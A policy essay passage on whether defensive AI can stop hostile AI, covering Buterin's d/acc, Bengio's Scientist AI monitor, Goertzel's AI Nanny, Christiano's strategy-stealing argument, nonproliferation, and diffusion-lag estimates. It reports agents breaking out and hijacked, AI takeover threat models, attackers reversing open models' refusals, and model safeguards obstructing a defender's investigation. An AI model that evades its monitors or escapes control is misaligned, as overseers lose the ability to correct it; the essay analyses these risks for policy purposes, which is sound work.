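In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, calls for technology that keeps people safe without depending on how AI systems behave or assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs)" are in charge. The name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", an approach he first set out in 2023. It means speeding up technologies that are more useful for protection than for attack, and choosing the ones that do not hand more power to a central authority.

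Buterin thinks safety and freedom are linked. He expects a world where attack is easy to fall into a war of all against all and then rule by the strongest, whereas people who can easily defend themselves have less need of a ruler to protect them. He criticises those who want to spread AI widely but neglect defence, because this leaves the world open to either catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who never gives up power. He also criticises Bostrom's wearable surveillance tags for relying on a central authority, which is often itself the source of the risk.

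His example is a pandemic in 2042. Within a day of scientists sequencing the new virus, owners of pocket air testers can download an update that detects it. Instructions for making a vaccine with ordinary hospital equipment follow within weeks. Someone with a weak immune system has a personal AI, running on their own device, that recommends only the restaurants with the safest air. Two months later the outbreak is over, because about 60% of people followed simple advice about masks and staying at home, and filters had already cleaned most of the air. AI helps throughout, but much of the protection comes from the filters, which would clean the air whether or not anyone's AI was trustworthy.

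Buterin does not expect a balance between AI developers to maintain itself. On the Ethereum network, the share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70% to below 45% only because the community worked for years to stop any single program from dominating. He fears that if AI can improve itself, the strongest system could pull ahead before anyone had time to restore the balance. Ethereum's experience is some of the little practical evidence that bears on Altman's hope. It is discouraging, though keeping a blockchain decentralised is a very different task from keeping AI companies evenly matched.

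The criticism Buterin found most compelling is that there may be too little time. A defence-first approach might work if strong AI were fifty years away. But if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, people cannot build all those filters and secure computers in time, and will also have to slow the dangerous technology down. He accepts this and proposes two kinds of regulation.

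The milder option is legal liability for the users of AI and for the companies that develop it or offer it as a service. Buterin would also consider holding liable the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe. This would give everyone with a computer network a reason to secure it, though it seems harsh on victims such as a hacked hospital. Liability would not apply to armed forces, which Buterin thinks are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI.

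If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, each signed an approval every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so nobody could approve only their friends' chips.

This brings Buterin close to the supporters of restricted access and conflicts somewhat with his dislike of central power. He partly addresses the conflict by exempting consumer hardware and making selective use impossible. But the switch would also stop most defensive AI, so it would help only if defenders could use the time for work that needs little computing, such as installing filters and making vaccines.

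Buterin returned to the subject in July 2025 in a response to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He objected that one AI's powers grow enormously in the story while everyone else's defences barely improve. He still favoured slowing down, but he thought it unwise to rely on one well-meaning leader racing far ahead, because the rest of the world would have nothing to defend itself with if the leader went wrong.

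### Defensive laboratories and an AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, argued in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2023) that regulation would make dangerous AI rarer but would not eliminate it. He therefore called for countermeasures, which might themselves require very powerful AI. He wanted several highly secure laboratories to develop them under multilateral oversight, independently of commercial interests.

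Having several laboratories matters because the others could respond if one lost control of its system or its government misused it. Oversight is also important, since whoever has the best defensive AI can probably attack with it.

A defensive system might still be misaligned. Bengio's later answer to this danger is *Scientist AI*, which he and other colleagues described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). A Scientist AI would form theories that explain the available data, and answer questions with probabilities that reflect how uncertain those theories are. Unlike an ordinary AI agent, which chooses actions that serve a goal, it would have no goals in the world.

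One of its jobs would be to supervise agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, averaged over all the theories it considered credible:

P(harm) = Σ P(theory) × P(harm if that theory is true).

Suppose an agent wants to install a patch on a hospital's ventilators, and the hospital's software blocks any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm. A theory with 99% credibility implies that the patch is harmless. Another, with 1% credibility, implies a 50% chance that the ventilators will restart while patients are using them. The credibility-weighted average risk is 0.5%, fifty times the limit, so the software blocks the patch until an engineer has looked at it, whereas software that used only the most credible theory would have allowed it.

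Scientist AI would not restrain an attacker, who would run an agent without it. It would help indirectly, because a trustworthy supervisor would let defenders use strong agents that would otherwise be too unreliable. But it would also slow defenders down, as the blocked patch shows. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. The difficult part will be building a supervisor that understands an agent's plans as well as the agent does.

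### A single guardian

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested in 2012 that humanity might consider building an "AI Nanny". It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to worldwide surveillance, and control a large force of robots. Its task would be to stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its mission while people worked out how to handle more advanced AI.

Goertzel's precautions are all built into the AI itself. The Nanny would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would also have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel offered this as a possibility worth serious study and did not claim it was the right plan.

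A guardian like this would solve the coordination problem between rival states and leave the apocalyptic residual very little room to act. It is in effect Bostrom's panopticon with a machine in place of the officers. But nobody could correct a mistake in its goals, because it would be designed to be more powerful than anything else on Earth. A malicious insider who tampered with it before it was switched on would take control of everything at once.

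| Proposal | Who holds the AI | How many systems | Who commands them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide distribution (Altman, Musk, LeCun) | Everyone, with institutions best equipped | Very many | Each owner |
| Mutual accountability (Brin) | Trusted hosts keep each system's kernel | A limited number of near-equals, plus those they vouch for | Largely the systems themselves, with human influence on the rules |
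| Defensive technology first (Buterin) | Individuals and local institutions | Many, preferably tools | Their users |
| Defensive laboratories (Bengio, 2023) | Secure non-commercial laboratories | Several | The laboratories, under multilateral oversight |
| Scientist AI (Bengio, 2025) | Laboratories and operators of AI agents | As many as there are agents to supervise | Nobody gives it goals, and operators set the limits |
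| AI Nanny (Goertzel) | Its builders at first, then nobody | One | The system itself, within built-in goals |

Some of these proposals would work well together. Bengio's laboratories could build Buterin's tools, for example. Others are incompatible. Goertzel's guardian would presumably have to shut down any of Brin's rival AIs that threatened its mission. So "good AI will stop bad AI" covers several positions, and evidence for one can count against another.

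### Why the majority might keep its lead

Every version with many systems needs a reason to think that a well-resourced majority will stay ahead of a clever minority. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the best one available in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), which borrows an idea from the mathematics of games.

In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, ignore it, and then follow the same strategy as if moving second. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

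Christiano assumes that something similar holds for influence over the future. Whatever strategy an AI with unintended aims might use to gain influence, a group of humans with similar resources can use one that gains about as much. He means *flexible* influence, such as money, computers and knowledge, which people can keep now and decide how to use later. He was writing about misaligned AI, but the reasoning applies equally to a malicious person with an obedient AI.

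Imagine 100 groups that each hold one unit of the world's resources. One group is hostile, so it holds 1% of the total.

1. The hostile group finds the best possible plan. Suppose this is to put everything into AI and computers, which doubles its resources every year.
2. The other 99 groups copy the plan.
3. After five years the hostile group has 32 units and the others have 3,168 between them.
4. The hostile group still holds 1%.

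A cleverer plan would not help the malicious group, because the others could copy it too. If all 100 groups compete equally well for a fixed prize, each should get 1% of it on average, so the 99 friendly groups should together get 99%.

The argument is about shares, which limits its use for defence. It gives a reason to expect that a small hostile group will not take over the world, but much less reason to expect that the group cannot wreck it. The group in the example now has 32 times the resources for an attack, and defenders cannot cure anyone by making the same pathogen. The assumption fits a criminal or a state that wants money or power quite well, but it does not fit somebody who wants everyone to lose, because that person is not competing for a share.

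Christiano did not claim that the assumption is true. He treated it as a useful starting point and listed eleven ways in which it could fail:

- People may be unable to build AI that reliably works for them. They then cannot copy someone who uses AI without caring about reliability. Human values may also drift over generations while a machine's goals stay fixed, and there may be further problems of this kind, such as designing institutions that last.
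- Human bodies are fragile. An AI can survive conditions that would kill the people on the other side, who must spend resources on staying alive.
- People are open to manipulation, which is a weakness in itself. It may also be easier to persuade them of some things than others, which favours whoever benefits from the easy message.
- A side that has less to lose from a breakdown can drive a harder bargain, and a side that is willing to gamble with everyone's survival has options that a careful one refuses.
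- Hostile AIs may find it easier to act together than 99 groups of humans do.
- People want other things besides influence over the distant future, so they spend much of what they have on the present.
- A more speculative exception involves the possibility that some of the parties are living in computer simulations.

The exception about present spending is easy to underestimate. In Christiano's example, a hostile AI with 1% of the world's resources spends all of them on gaining influence, while humans spend a tenth of theirs. The AI then spends 1 unit against the humans' 9.9 and should expect about 9% of the influence.

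The gap also compounds. If the friendly groups among the 100 invest only a tenth of their resources each year and use the rest to keep things as they are, while the hostile group invests everything, the friendly total grows by 10% a year and the hostile group's doubles. After five years the hostile group holds 17% of the world's resources, and after ten years it holds 80%. These figures are an illustration, since no real investment doubles every year for a decade, but hospitals do spend nearly all their money on patients, an expense attackers don't have.

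In a discussion of the post, Wei Dai raised another weakness. A defensive AI that defers to its users will also defer to their mistakes, which a hostile system can exploit. People also can't copy a strategy that is too complicated for them to understand. Christiano replied that he had in mind users who give a broad instruction, something like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it", and leave the planning to an AI as capable as the opponent's. This works only if people have solved the first problem on his list, since they would be giving a very capable system a lot of freedom. It also suits an investment fund better than a hospital, where somebody has to approve every change to the equipment.

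### Checks and balances inside a developer

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes a much more modest case for using AI against AI. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, published on Cold Takes, he suggests that people might use some AI systems to criticise, supervise and even rewrite others. No single system would have to be safe by itself, as long as the whole arrangement protected human interests.

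He explains the idea with an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must choose an adult to run it. Some candidates are honest and some are schemers, and the child cannot tell them apart. But the child might ask the candidates to evaluate one another, and would then only need to check some basic facts.

Using one AI to report on another relies on some claims being much easier to check than to discover. If an AI reports that another has hidden a back door in a program, it can point to the line, and an engineer can test it. But the engineer could do little to check a report that the other AI's ten-year business plan will slowly ruin the company.

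Karnofsky has two other hopes that could support this one. Researchers might learn to read enough of a model's internal workings to tell whether it is being deceptive. He put the chance of this at about 50% if they had less than a decade before AI transformed the world. Developers might also build deliberately limited systems, such as ones that plan only a few hours ahead, and use them to patch the security holes that dangerous AI would otherwise exploit. He expects unlimited systems to be more powerful eventually, so much depends on how long developers are willing to keep using limited ones. He gives no firm forecast in Cold Takes, but he thinks these hopes look much better if developers move cautiously than if they race. He has little sympathy for anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

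His claim is easier to believe than Altman's or Brin's because it is narrower. It addresses misalignment in systems that someone responsible already supervises. The same checks could catch an insider who tampered with a developer's models, but they would have no effect on a copy that a criminal runs at home.

### AI against AI as a product

By September 2026, technology companies were promoting AI as a defense against AI. Bomey and Sabin (2026) reported in *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* that industry executives and researchers saw more AI as the surest answer to a growing security crisis. Axios had just revealed that researchers were investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents, when the public knew of only dozens.

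The executives' case starts from the difficulty of writing rules. One compared it to keeping a teenager indoors at night. Parents can forbid leaving through the doors, garage or windows, but few would think to forbid building a bulldozer and driving it through the wall. AI might think of more of these escapes than people can, so the executives wanted it to help write the restrictions, secure the systems, and investigate and stop agents that broke out.

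The chip designer Nvidia announced an open-source platform for monitoring AI agents and, if necessary, quarantining them, with more than 100 other companies taking part. The platform can strengthen operator control in the firms that install it and might help when an outsider hijacks a firm's agents, but attackers will not install it on their own agents.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC that everyone should hope AI safety is an engineering problem, because otherwise "it's not solvable". He added that companies must believe they can solve it, since they keep building more advanced models. That is weak evidence, because companies also keep building when the product is profitable and they fear that a competitor will build it first.

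The July break-in at Hugging Face provides a better argument. When the company tried to analyse what OpenAI's agents had done, the safeguards on American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, interfered with the work, so it used a Chinese model instead. AI did help the victim investigate an attack by AI, as supporters of countervailing AI would expect, but only because a capable model without those restrictions was available. The incident therefore also shows that strong safeguards can hinder defenders.

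Bomey and Sabin add that some security teams are already overwhelmed by the changing threats and the choice of products. Microsoft, Cisco, Google and CrowdStrike have introduced AI models for security, and Palo Alto Networks has launched a service that looks for flaws and recommends fixes.

All these companies gain if customers believe that the risks of AI call for more AI, and Nvidia gains whichever product they choose. Brad Gastwirth, a market analyst at Circular Technology, pointed out that security models running alongside a company's agents create new demand for computing. If every agent needed a security model of the same size, the computing bill would double. Nvidia can afford to give the monitoring software away because the security models will also need chips. This commercial interest is a reason for buyers to want independent tests, though it doesn't make the claim false.

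## The case for keeping dangerous AI out of malicious hands, and how long that can last

A hospital would need less protection from AI attacks if fewer malicious actors had dangerous AI. Supporters of restricted access accept that anyone who holds a model's weights can get around its safeguards, so they want to keep the weights from ever reaching malicious actors. Society could then keep control without needing defensive AI to beat hostile AI.

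### Chips, weights and safeguards

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out a plan of this kind in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Part of their paper is about rivalry between states, which they expect to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks dominance. For terrorists and other rogue actors they propose *nonproliferation*, a term from nuclear policy for stopping the spread of weapons. It has three levers:

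- *Compute security* means knowing where advanced AI chips are and restricting who gets them. Features in a chip's built-in software could help, for example by confirming its location.
- *Information security* means locking down access to the weights of dangerous models, so that neither hackers nor employees can copy them.
- *AI safeguards* are the refusals, filters and customer checks that make a developer's own service less useful to an attacker.

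OpenAI offers its security model GPT-6 Cyber only to customers it has vetted. Tests of the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A list of those flaws would have been worth a lot of money to a criminal gang.

Chip controls make it harder to train a model, information security makes it harder to steal one, and safeguards make it harder to misuse one through an ordinary account. But a malicious actor can also download a model if its developer has published the weights. Keeping dangerous AI out of malicious hands therefore requires developers everywhere to keep the weights of dangerous models private, whether by choice or by law.

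Neither condition held in 2026. Chinese companies kept publishing the weights of strong models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for openness, reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. The White House set up a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking ability of certain closed models, but the framework did not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

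### The comparison with fissile material

Nuclear nonproliferation is the obvious precedent. Few organisations can make the material for a bomb. Similarly, a leading AI model needs very large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. In both cases governments can monitor a scarce physical input, which is much easier than monitoring everyone who might have bad intentions.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* describes nuclear nonproliferation as at least somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium. Even with that advantage, it lists an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation among the things the effort required.

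AI chips are a weaker bottleneck than weapons-grade uranium. They have millions of legitimate uses, whereas few people have an innocent reason to want the uranium. Stolen model weights, unlike stolen uranium, can also be copied and passed on to others. And the number of chips needed for a dangerous capability keeps falling, which is the main objection in Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

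Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, imagines that every year a small nuclear weapon takes less uranium to build, and the uranium needs less enrichment. At first, inspectors could watch a few big facilities. Eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become both more invasive and less effective. This resembles Bostrom's thought experiment about a nuclear bomb that is easy to make, but here the bomb becomes easier to make gradually, which gives people some time to prepare.

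### The view that nobody should have it

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep dangerous AI from the wrong people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think no one should have *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than humans. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reject the idea that well-meaning developers should race to build it before malicious ones do.

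They argue that current methods do not produce AI that does what its operators intend. Engineers normally fix such problems by trial and error, but an error with superintelligence would kill everyone, so there would be no second attempt. They compare AI developers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl reactor, whose machine was well understood and who had a safety manual, although they neglected it. On this view, the builder's character makes no difference, because the AI would not share the builder's aims.

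This argument is about misalignment, and it would apply even if there were no malicious actors. If it is right, a defensive superintelligence is as dangerous as a hostile one, and the only safe policy is for every country to stop building superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a halt is possible, and perhaps not even very hard once world leaders see the danger.

Their claim that AI researchers have almost no chance of success is much harder to establish than the claim that success is uncertain. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that developers do not fully control today's agents. But OpenAI's tests suggest that training can remove some kinds of disobedience, though nobody can yet test whether this would still work on a superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky, who distrusts any forecast of AI takeover above 90%, would presumably think them overconfident. Someone could reject their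 near-certainty and still think the risk of failure is far too high to accept.

A ban on building superintelligence is also easier to enforce than a ban on every model that could help a terrorist, at least at first, because it applies only to the few organisations with enormous computing clusters. Falling costs would later make both bans harder to enforce. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that publishing research on more efficient AI methods should be illegal. That would be a remarkable restriction on science, but a limit on chips would need something like it to remain effective.

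### Why a dangerous capability gets cheaper

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained why the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Chip makers sell more computing power per dollar each year, and researchers find training methods that need less of it to reach the same result, so the cost falls by the product of the two improvements.

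Suppose it costs $100 million today to train a model that can do something dangerous. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, and each year better methods halve the computing needed, the cost falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year. It would be $12.5 million after two years, $1.6 million after four and about $200,000 after six. These rates are only illustrative, but any steady decline would eventually make the cost just as low.

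Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects of AI progress. The *access effect* is that more people can afford a given capability, and the *performance effect* is that the richest developers get more capability for their money. So the leaders can stay well ahead while everyone behind them gains capabilities they couldn't afford before.

Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target, *frontier targets* and *fixed-capability targets*. A government that wants to know who is building the world's most advanced AI has a frontier target and can concentrate on the largest computing clusters. A government that wants to prevent novices from making smallpox has a fixed-capability target. The knowledge required does not increase as models improve, so the government has to control more and more computers over time.

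If chip controls make computing ten times as expensive for a terrorist group, then in the example above they delay the group by about 2.2 years, which is how long the cost takes to fall tenfold. Making it a hundred times as expensive would delay the group by 4.4 years. The delay might be well worth having, but each extra year requires much stricter controls than the last.

Most malicious actors will never train a leading model. They only need to run one that someone else has trained, and that is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier (*Open-weight models*). Export controls are poorly suited to restricting consumer hardware.

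Developers can also catch up by *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's answers. The White House claimed that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had built its open-weight model Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, although Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* notes that some experts doubted the claim. Distillation requires the stronger model's answers but not its weights, so even perfectly protecting the weights from theft would not prevent it.

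### Restriction as a way to buy time

Toner accepts most of the case for worrying about misuse. She agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that enough people would attempt them, and that society is not ready to stop them reliably. But she thinks indefinite nonproliferation would fail and would damage freedom.

She proposes treating the period before a dangerous capability spreads as an *adaptation buffer*, when people know what malicious actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For example, power grid operators could get help reworking their security, and security companies could build the newest AI capabilities into widely used defensive software. Governments could plan how to recover from a major attack, stockpile protective equipment and screen orders for dangerous biological materials. She offers these as sketches because she is not an expert in cybersecurity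 or biosecurity.

Much of this does not need AI, so her approach overlaps with Buterin's and goes beyond hoping that good AI will stop bad AI.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They defined adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent. Society can do this by making harmful uses less likely, stopping an attempted attack from doing damage, or limiting the damage afterwards. For instance, a hospital with offline backups can survive a ransomware attack that it failed to prevent.

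Toner sees two good ways to lengthen the buffer. One is limited restriction, such as keeping a new frontier model private for some months before anyone releases an open equivalent. The other is to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparation can begin before they arrive. She approves of companies that test how much their models help people make biological weapons, because the results give everyone else a warning.

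Toner found that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two, prevent China from stealing American models and give defenders a head start. Some are more worried about AI takeover than about terrorists, and they expect AI to advance so quickly that restrictions would not have to last long. Toner thinks they would be more convincing if they explained this, because a permanent system for keeping AI from terrorists sounds oppressive and unworkable.

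She acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, which is a serious weakness in her own proposal. Several threats might arrive at once, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also excludes AI takeover from her argument, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of living with machines more capable than themselves. Her argument therefore conflicts less with Yudkowsky and Soares than one might expect, since they are mostly talking about takeover.

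Some officials seem to have reached a similar conclusion about hacking. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a joint call to action. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interpreted it as a sign that the agencies no longer believed powerful hacking ability could be confined to people with good intentions. His reading fits their decision to urge everyone to prepare.

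### How long the lag is

Researchers usually estimate the diffusion lag from open-weight models, because anyone can obtain them. They take a new open model, find the earliest closed model that did equally well, and measure the time between the two releases.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the hacking ability of open and closed models in July 2026. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. GLM-5.2 was therefore four to seven months behind. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

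Similarly, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged GLM-5.2 about equal in hacking to a model from February and about equal overall to one from December 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a lag of 5.7 months, from a Lyptus Research study that used 291 tasks.

Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many tests, showed open-weight models lagging by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla found almost the same lag using the length of tasks models can complete. The newest figures are in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, and Raschka's (2026) *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December.

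| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| Lyptus Research | 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
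| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

All of these estimates fall between three and seven months, which is short compared with the "months or years" Toner had in mind. This strengthens her case against relying on permanent restriction but makes the buffer less useful. The researchers used different tests, so the figures do not show a clear trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed, but Barry's later figure is near the top of AISI's range.

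An average can also hide a large gap between models in the skill that matters most. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) compared Moonshot's new model with its rivals on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models turned 20 of the flaws into attacks that gave full control of the target, while Kimi K3 did this with none.

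But Kimi K3, an open-weight model, also completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, about three months earlier in April, and did so much more reliably. AISI had warned that its estimate of four to seven months might not apply to the jump in ability that Mythos Preview represented. Kimi K3 completed this test sooner than the estimate, but no open-weight model had reproduced the jump on the other test.

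Public tests may overstate the abilities of open models, because developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests, compared with private ones, understated how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's figure of four months, the real lag would be nearly eight. Other errors make open models look weaker than they are. Some companies that host them run them badly, and AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested.

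Malicious actors may also get a capability before or after an open model catches up. The Chinese spies who used Claude Code in 2025 had no lag, because they tricked a frontier model on its developer's own service. Someone who stole a model could get its capabilities nearly as quickly. A less skilled criminal may need months to learn to use a new open model, or may wait until someone sells a convenient tool based on it.

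Peter Haigh forecasts that open models will match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Astra came out in September 2026, so his forecast implies a lag of between four and sixteen months. A range that wide is reasonable given how little anyone knows about the next jump in capability.

### How well safeguards survive publication

Publishing a model for download immediately removes most safeguards, because the developer can monitor users, filter their requests and ban them only on computers it controls. The developer also cannot fix a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded. AISI describes these losses as permanent.

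Trained refusals remain because they are part of the weights, but AISI says users can often reverse them easily. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might resist prompts designed to bypass its rules better than other Chinese open-weight models did, but noted that people who run the model themselves can still circumvent its safeguards.

Some developers have hardly tried to stop their models from helping with hacking. GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to develop attacks, and The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 assisted with attacks without resistance. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but its refusals delayed AISI's testers only briefly. GLM-5.2 also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

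A more durable approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material on biological threats from the training text. The models kept their general abilities and resisted considerable retraining on that subject, although they could still use the information if someone supplied it. The approach is promising for biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge is specialised, but less so for hacking, because a model that can repair software has to understand how software goes wrong.

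For now, anyone planning defences should assume that a competent attacker can use everything a published model can do. Running the model may also cost very little. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attack attempt costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of the three at such attacks, so an attacker using it might need many more attempts.

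### Working out the exposure window

The exposure window is the time it takes to put defences in place minus the diffusion lag, which is the time it takes attackers to get the capability. Both are counted from the day the capability first appears at a leading developer. If defences take 12 months and the lag is 4 months, the window is 8 months. If defenders are ready before attackers get the capability, there is no window.

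The 12-month figure is an assumption. Some software companies can repair a flaw in days, while an old machine in a hospital may stay vulnerable for years. If 12 months were right for hacking, AISI's figure of a six-to-ten-month lag for open models released from January to September 2025 would have meant a window of two to six months. Its later figure of four to seven months would mean a window of five to eight months.

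| Policy | Months until defences are ready | Diffusion lag in months | Exposure window in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Restriction adds 3 months to the lag | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Defenders work 3 months faster | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Both | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Both, and a forecast lets defenders start 2 months early | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Delaying attackers by a month shortens the window as much as getting defences ready a month sooner, so supporters of restriction and supporters of defence have less reason to disagree than you would think from their rhetoric. In this example, neither policy closes the window alone, but both combined with a good forecast do.

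Because defences arrive gradually, the harm depends on how many targets are exposed during the window as well as how long it lasts. Suppose defenders protect hospitals at a steady rate over the 12 months. With a lag of 4 months, two-thirds of the hospitals are still exposed when attackers get the capability, and the number falls to zero over the next 8 months. On average a third are exposed during those 8 months, which is equivalent to leaving every hospital exposed for 2.7 months. With a lag of 6 months, half are exposed at the start, and the total is equivalent to 1.5 months. Two extra months of restriction therefore shorten the window by a quarter but cut total exposure by almost half.

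Delay is worth much less if nobody uses it to prepare. If the hospitals do nothing until an attack happens, restriction only postpones the attack. If no defence exists, no finite delay is enough. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably say this is our position with superintelligence, which is why they want a ban rather than a temporary delay.

Windows can also overlap. If a new dangerous capability appears every 4 months and each has an 8-month window, attackers will always have two capabilities that defenders cannot yet counter. A hospital's engineers would then be working on two defences at once, which would probably make each one take longer.

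Restricting access to AI can weaken defence when it also keeps defenders out. If a rule adds 3 months to the lag but hospitals then wait 4 more months for the tools they need, the window grows from 8 months to 9. Safeguards on American models have already hindered one defender, Hugging Face, which turned to GLM-5.2 when investigating the July break-in.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, head of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this overstates the benefit of openness. He told The Next Web that the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both can be right, because a security company can use a new model immediately, while a hospital has to wait for somebody to turn it into a product and install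 it.

Approved access, which OpenAI uses for GPT-6 Cyber, is meant to give defenders the model while keeping it from attackers. It works best for organisations that can pass a security check and have staff who know how to use the model, such as the makers of Firefox. A small hospital with one overworked technician probably doesn't meet both conditions, so its protection depends on whether its suppliers do.

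## Why a well-behaved AI might fail to stop a hostile one

Sceptics doubt that an excellent defensive model would be enough, even if the small hospital's supplier gets one. Steve Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that good AGIs (artificial general intelligences, which can do most of the intellectual work that people can) would often fail to protect people from bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs, and defenders may lack resources or need to stop anyone from building a bad AGI. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The measures he thinks might work are extreme, such as forcibly preventing the creation of all AGIs, and he considers them unlikely.

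In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025), Otto Barten and Sammy Martin conclude that nobody knows whether a defensive AI that does what its operators intend could stop a hostile AI capable of taking over the world. They therefore think humanity might be in mortal danger even after developers solve alignment.

According to these arguments, a defensive AI can stop a hostile one only if it is reliably aligned, acts in time, covers every route where one successful attack would be enough, and has people's permission to act.

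### A careful developer against a careless one

In December 2015 Sam Altman and Elon Musk said that having many AIs would keep the occasional "Dr. Evil" in check. The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He thought they had skipped the hard part, which was getting a superintelligent AI to obey anyone. Alexander expected the first superintelligence to obey nobody, and wrote that if Dr. Evil could get one to do what he wanted, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory".

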